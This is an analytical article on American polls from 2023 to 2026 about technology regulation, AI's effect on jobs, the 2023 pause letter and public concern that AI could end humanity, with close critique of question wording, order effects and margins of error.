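Sixty-four percent of Americans in the January technology survey wanted more regulation of the technology industry, and 19% were not sure. On 26–30 January, YouGov polled Americans on 30 specific policies for Congress, some of them suggested with help from ChatGPT. Each of the 1,000 respondents was asked about 20 of the policies, so the margin of error for a single policy is about 4.5 points. Every policy had more supporters than opponents.

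| Policy | Support |
|---|---|
| Let users opt out of targeted advertising | 81% |
| Require transparency in algorithms that recommend content | 73% |
| Regulate automated accounts, or bots | 71% |
| Require regular audits of algorithms for bias and discrimination | 70% |
| Regulate algorithms in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, mortgages and health care | 59% |
| Ban facial recognition by law enforcement | 45% |

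More than half of both Democrats and Republicans supported every policy except the ban on facial recognition, which 50% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favored. The largest gap between the parties was 13 points, on funding to train workers affected by automation and technological change, which 70% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported.

These policies concern technology in general. Companies used algorithms to recommend videos and screen loan applications long before ChatGPT, so someone could want those algorithms audited without having an opinion about chatbots.

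The format probably inflated support. All 30 policies called for more government action, and YouGov described them in broad terms with no costs or counter-arguments. That invites acquiescence. If a share *a* of respondents supported whatever they saw, and *s* is the published level of support, then support among everyone else was:

(s − a) / (1 − a)

Under the harsh assumption that 20% of respondents supported policies automatically (*a* = 20%), support among the remaining respondents would be about 63% for algorithm audits but only 49% for regulating high-stakes algorithms. The finding that every policy had more support than opposition is less secure. The facial recognition ban led by only 14 points (45% to 31%), so it would lose its lead if more than 14% of respondents had supported it automatically.

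Most respondents evidently distinguished between the policies, so a tendency to agree with any proposal cannot explain the whole pattern. Support ranged from 45% to 81%, and the share who were unsure reached 34% on encouraging open-source and decentralized technology.

### Regulating AI at work

In March, YouGov asked more directly about AI: whether the government should regulate its use in the workplace. Fifty percent of Americans said yes, 24% said no, and about a quarter were unsure. It is easier to disagree with a yes-or-no question than with a long list of attractive proposals, but "yes" may still have been the easier answer for people without an opinion. This question did not mention costs either.

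Support for regulation was much higher among workers who used AI very often (75%) than among those who never used it (46%). This is surprising because frequent users were also the most supportive of AI. They may have seen more clearly what employers could do with it. Politics may also explain a little of the gap, since in July 2023 Democrats were more likely than Republicans both to use AI at work and to want it regulated.

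Careless answers are another possible cause. In January, 6% of adults used AI tools very often. If the share of workers who used them that often in March was similar, the 75% is based on about 60 people and has a margin of error of 13 points. "Very often" comes first in YouGov's published list of answers about AI use, and "yes" comes first in its later workplace question, so people who chose the first option each time would look like heavy users who wanted regulation. If just over half of the 60, or about 3% of all the workers in the poll, had answered that way, and the others had felt the same as people who never used AI, support would still have been 75%.

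### A poll with a counter-argument

Change Research put support for regulation to a harder test than YouGov did by asking voters which of two statements they agreed with more. The first was that Congress should regulate the safe use of AI to protect jobs and national security and prevent fraud. The second was that Congress should let entrepreneurs and experts build the technology safely, without stifling products that could save lives and strengthen the economy. Voters preferred the first statement by 66% to 18%, including majorities of Democrats (82%), independents (60%) and Republicans (51%).

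Support therefore held up when voters saw an argument against regulation, although the choice was not perfectly balanced. The first statement named three popular goals, and the poll memo urged Congress and the Biden administration to write rules for AI. In the same poll, only 50% agreed that regulation of business in general was necessary to protect the public interest, while 41% said it usually did more harm than good. Some voters who distrusted regulation in principle evidently wanted it for AI.

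Seventy-one percent said the federal government was doing a "not so good" or "poor" job of regulating technology and ensuring its safe use. Change Research also found that 61% wanted the technology industry more regulated, including 76% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. The overall figure was close to YouGov's 64% in January, but the party divide was much wider than YouGov had found on most of its 30 policies. Republicans may have been more willing to support particular rules, especially on privacy, than regulation in general.

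### Jobs in later polls

YouGov has repeated the question about workers' own industries several times, including in *AI and Jobs* (2023) and *AI and Jobs* (2024). From July 2023 it also reported how many workers were very or somewhat concerned that they would lose their job or have their hours or salary cut because of AI.

| Fieldwork | Fewer jobs in own industry | More jobs | No effect | Concerned for own job, hours or pay |
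|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 29% | 12% | 42% | – |
| June 2023 | 33% | 16% | 34% | – |
| July 2023 | 41% | 13% | 25% | 35% |
| March 2024 | 43% | 13% | 31% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 48% | 11% | 28% | 33% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 41% | 11% | 31% | 36% |

The 12-point rise between March and July 2023 is too large to be due to chance, and the share who expected no effect fell steeply over the same period. All the differences since then could be due to chance. The peak of 48% is based on only 434 workers.

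News coverage gave a different impression by leaving out some of these polls. The Hill's *Americans split on whether they think AI will make job market worse* reported the August 2024 result as a rise from 29% to 41% to 48%. YouGov's *How Americans feel about AI's role in their careers* reported a nine-point increase from June 2023 to March 2024. It left out the July 2023 poll, after which the figure had risen by only two points.

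Americans' concern about their own jobs has hardly changed. The share of adults who said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI was 2% in both July 2023 and spring 2026. But the share expecting fewer American jobs rose by ten points between June 2023 and spring 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs.

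Quinnipiac found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic, the opposite of the January 2023 pattern. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they relied on. The reversal isn't certain, because a CBS News poll by YouGov found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs.

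Job losses still rank below many other worries about AI. In spring 2026, 45% of Americans were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs. Larger shares were very concerned about ten of the 15 dangers on YouGov's list, led by deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio) at 63%.

### Regulation in later polls

Support for government regulation of AI at work was still 50% in July 2023 and rose to 56% by August 2024, while opposition fell from 21% to 18%. The six-point rise is slightly more than chance would explain. Most of it came from independents, whose support rose from 41% to 52%.

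Questions about regulating AI in general have produced larger majorities.

| Fieldwork | Question | For regulation | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Should government regulate AI at work? | 50% | 24% |
| May 2023 | How much should government regulate AI? | 72% somewhat or heavily | 8% not at all |
| July 2023 | Should government regulate AI at work? | 50% | 21% |
| August 2024 | Should government regulate AI at work? | 56% | 18% |
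| 31 March–2 April 2026 | Should AI be more or less regulated? | 75% more | 4% less |

The increase from 50% in March 2023 to 72% in May does not show that opinion changed. The May question covered all uses of AI, and people who wanted only moderate rules could choose "somewhat". YouGov also conducted the May poll the week after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for new regulation. In that poll, 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans were in favor.

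By 2026, 48% of Americans wanted AI to be much more regulated, 27% wanted it somewhat more regulated and 9% wanted no change. In the same survey, 31% supported letting the federal government block states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure.

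## The pause letter and fear of extinction in the April 2023 polls

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), gave pollsters a specific proposal to test. It called for a public and verifiable halt in training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter did not call for a halt to AI development in general.

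Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio signed it, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports. So did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March. The letter leaked onto social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added some false names early on. The total eventually passed 31,000.

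### The one-day poll of 3 April

YouGov asked 20,810 adults three questions on 3 April. The first was how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Of the respondents, 57% thought this very or somewhat likely, 23% thought it unlikely, 6% said it had already happened, and 15% were not sure.

For the second question, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether respondents would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported it, including 41% who strongly supported it. Thirteen percent opposed it and 18% were not sure.

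The third question was how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned (19% very, 27% somewhat), 40% were not (23% not very, 17% not at all) and 13% were not sure.

The pause question gave the signatories' fears but no argument against them, which probably raised support for a pause. It also came just before the extinction question, so reading about "profound risks" may have raised the concern people reported there.

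The pause question was also vaguer than the letter, which proposed a halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4. "Some kinds of AI development" could make respondents think of fake videos or armed robots, and the halt would not have stopped either. The 69% therefore measures support for slowing AI down in some way more than support for the letter's proposal.

### The redesigned poll

YouGov responded to criticism of the poll in the media and on social media by running a second one on 7–11 April.

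| | 3 April | 7–11 April |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20,810 adults | 1,000 adult citizens |
| Opening questions | Will AI become more intelligent than people? | How likely is human extinction within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerning is it, whatever the cause? |
| Extinction caused by AI | Concern only | Likelihood first, then concern, except for people who answered "impossible" |
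| Other causes of extinction | None | Eight |
| Pause question | Before the extinction question | After it |
| Pause wording | Signatories' fears only | One of three wordings, assigned at random |

Concern about AI hardly changed. YouGov found that 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again a total of 46%. Ten percent thought it was impossible for AI to end the human race.

The share who were not concerned did rise, from 40% in the first poll to 47% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running catalogue of polls. The 47% must include the people who answered "impossible", since the shares would otherwise add up to more than 100%. Concerned Americans outnumbered unconcerned ones by six points in the first poll, but the two groups were about equal in the second.

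The matching 46% is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that question order had no effect, because YouGov made several changes at once and they could have cancelled out. For example, dropping the "profound risks" wording should have lowered concern about AI, while opening with questions about human extinction could have raised it.

### Three wordings of the pause question

YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment that randomly assigned respondents one of three wordings of the pause question. The first gave no arguments, the second repeated the wording of 3 April, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

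| Wording, 7–11 April | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Signatories' fears only (original) | 61% | 19% |
| Both sides | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The experiment was too small to show that. About 333 people answered each version, and if the weights varied as much as in January, the margins were:

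one wording: 1.96 × √(0.25/333 × 1.41) = 0.064

difference between two wordings: 0.064 × √2 = 0.090

The original wording got four points more support than the version with no arguments. The margin of error on that difference was nine points, so the true effect could have been between a five-point drop in support and a 13-point rise. YouGov would have needed roughly 1,600 people per wording to distinguish a four-point difference from chance. The one-day poll of 3 April had enough respondents for about 6,900 per wording, so YouGov could have detected an effect of about two points by splitting the ballot there.

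The design may also have hidden an effect. All respondents had considered whether AI might end the human race before they reached the pause question. Even those who saw no arguments had therefore been strongly reminded of the risks, and reading about the signatories' fears may have added little. The two-sided version was also not fully balanced, since it set "more than 1,000 technology leaders" against unnamed critics.

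In the experiment, majority support did not depend on hearing only the signatories' side. Support in the two-sided version was about 54% even at the lower end of the margin of error.

### Why support fell from 69% to 61%

Support under the original wording was eight points lower in the second poll than in the first. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of at most about six points, so something else probably contributed.

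Excluding non-citizens can explain only part of the drop. They make up less than a tenth of American adults, so even if all of them had supported a pause, including them would have raised the 61% to no more than 65%. The two polls also differed in sampling and weighting, because YouGov used its simpler Daily Questions process for the first.

Timing may also have mattered, since the first poll took place within a week of the heaviest news coverage of the letter, and people had more time to hear from its critics before the second. Question order could have mattered too. In the first poll, people had just considered whether AI would outsmart them, while in the second they had been rating nuclear war and pandemics, which may have made AI seem less urgent. The polls differed in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered most.

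### How AI ranked among other threats

AI came fifth of the nine possible causes of extinction in the second poll.

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
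| Alien invasion | 25% |

The bottom row is a useful yardstick. If a quarter of Americans will say they are concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, some of the 46% for AI probably reflects a similar readiness to express concern about whatever a survey mentions. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes. Even if all of them were clicking carelessly, 40% of the others would still have been concerned about AI:

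(0.46 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.40

Answers also changed when the poll named specific causes. Early in the poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction, so this figure should have been at least as high as the 66% for nuclear weapons. Only 17% were unconcerned about all nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of respondents must have expressed concern about a particular cause after expressing none about extinction in general.

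YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A named cause, such as nuclear war, is easier to picture than "the end of the human race". Some people may also have rated how terrible each event would be rather than how much they expected it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the answers about likelihood show a similar pattern. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 51% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within 1,000 years.

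Estimates of the probability of extinction are even less stable. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compares two polls from that year in which the median estimates of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by about the end of the century were 1% and 15%.

### Differences by age and AI use

Sixty percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Careless answers, which are more common among young people in opt-in polls, can't account for most of this gap. If young adults otherwise felt as older ones did, 43% of them would have had to choose a concerned answer automatically:

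(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

If there had been that many careless respondents, young people would also have looked more worried about nuclear weapons, but YouGov found no age difference there. The gap was about as wide for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion as for AI, and for extinction from any cause the gap was 62% to 29%. Most of the age difference therefore seems to come from how young people think about humanity's future, and little from anything particular to AI.

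People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were also more concerned (63%) than those who never used them (37%). Age explains some of this, because frequent users tend to be younger. Frequent users and people who never used AI were about equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. Using the tools may have convinced some of them that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Similarly, people who used AI frequently at work were more likely to want workplace rules. Frequent users of AI tools were also more likely than average to oppose a pause and much less likely to be unsure, so part of the gap may come from their having firmer opinions in general.

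### A second pollster's test

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, ran its own version of the YouGov questions that month. The report's summary dates the poll to 14 April, while its methodology section dates it to 21 April. Rethink Priorities recruited people through the survey marketplace Prolific and kept 2,444 of 2,523 respondents after attention checks and other exclusions. It then modeled how answers varied with traits such as age, education and party, and used the model to estimate how the whole adult population would answer.

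Its pause question mentioned that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, rather than "more than 1,000", and attributed the opposing argument to other technology leaders. Fifty-one percent supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov's two-sided wording got 60% to 20%. The neutral option explains little of the difference, because 24% took no side in this poll and about 20% took none in YouGov's. Among those who did take a side, support was:

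Rethink Priorities: 51 / (51 + 25) = 67%

YouGov, both sides: 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

The eight-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The Prolific sample may explain some of it, but the result also suggests that support depends partly on which side seems to have more experts. YouGov's experiment did not vary this.

In the Rethink Priorities poll, 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war. This is consistent with YouGov's 46%, because someone can be concerned about AI and still think nuclear war more likely. Extinction from AI seemed at least moderately likely within ten years to 9%, and within 50 years to 22%. In their daily lives, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

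The oldest group in this poll supported a pause the most, although belief that AI might cause extinction declined with age. Many older people must have had other reasons to support a pause. Across the whole sample, people who expected extinction within 50 years were more likely to support one, but so were people who expected AI to do more harm than good.

### Later questions about a pause

YouGov repeated the version with no arguments twice in 2023, and the results barely changed. In early June, 56% were in favor and 20% opposed. In late August, according to AI Impacts, 58% were in favor and 19% opposed. But strong support rose from 30% to 36% between the two polls, slightly more than chance would explain.

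Stricter proposals were less popular. In July, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, found that 49% of voters supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. In a March 2023 poll by Public First, 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

### Fear of extinction since 2023

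Fear that AI threatens humanity's existence was growing before the pause letter. Monmouth University found 55% worried about this in January 2023, up from 44% in 2015. YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race repeatedly since April 2023.

| Fieldwork | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | 40% |
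| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% | 47%* |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | 47% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | – |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% | 49% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% | – |
| 18 February–1 March 2026** | 2,177 citizens | 41% | 45% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% | 38% |

*Includes people who thought it impossible. **Asked about "a technology", not AI.

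Concern in November 2023 was only slightly lower than in April (YouGov, 2023). It then fell clearly, to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found almost the same level in March 2025. YouGov found that concern had risen again by June and was back near its 2023 level by spring 2026. The question was almost unchanged, but it came at the end of a long list of AI questions, just after one about the use of deadly force, which may have raised concern. The result from a few weeks earlier does not belong to the same series, because YouGov asked whether any technology would end the human race.

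By contrast, the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so fell from 63% in April 2023 to 60% in March 2025 and 54% in spring 2026, even though AI had become far more capable. The decline was entirely in the share who expected it to happen later, since the share who thought AI was already more intelligent rose from 6% to 10% over the three years.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).
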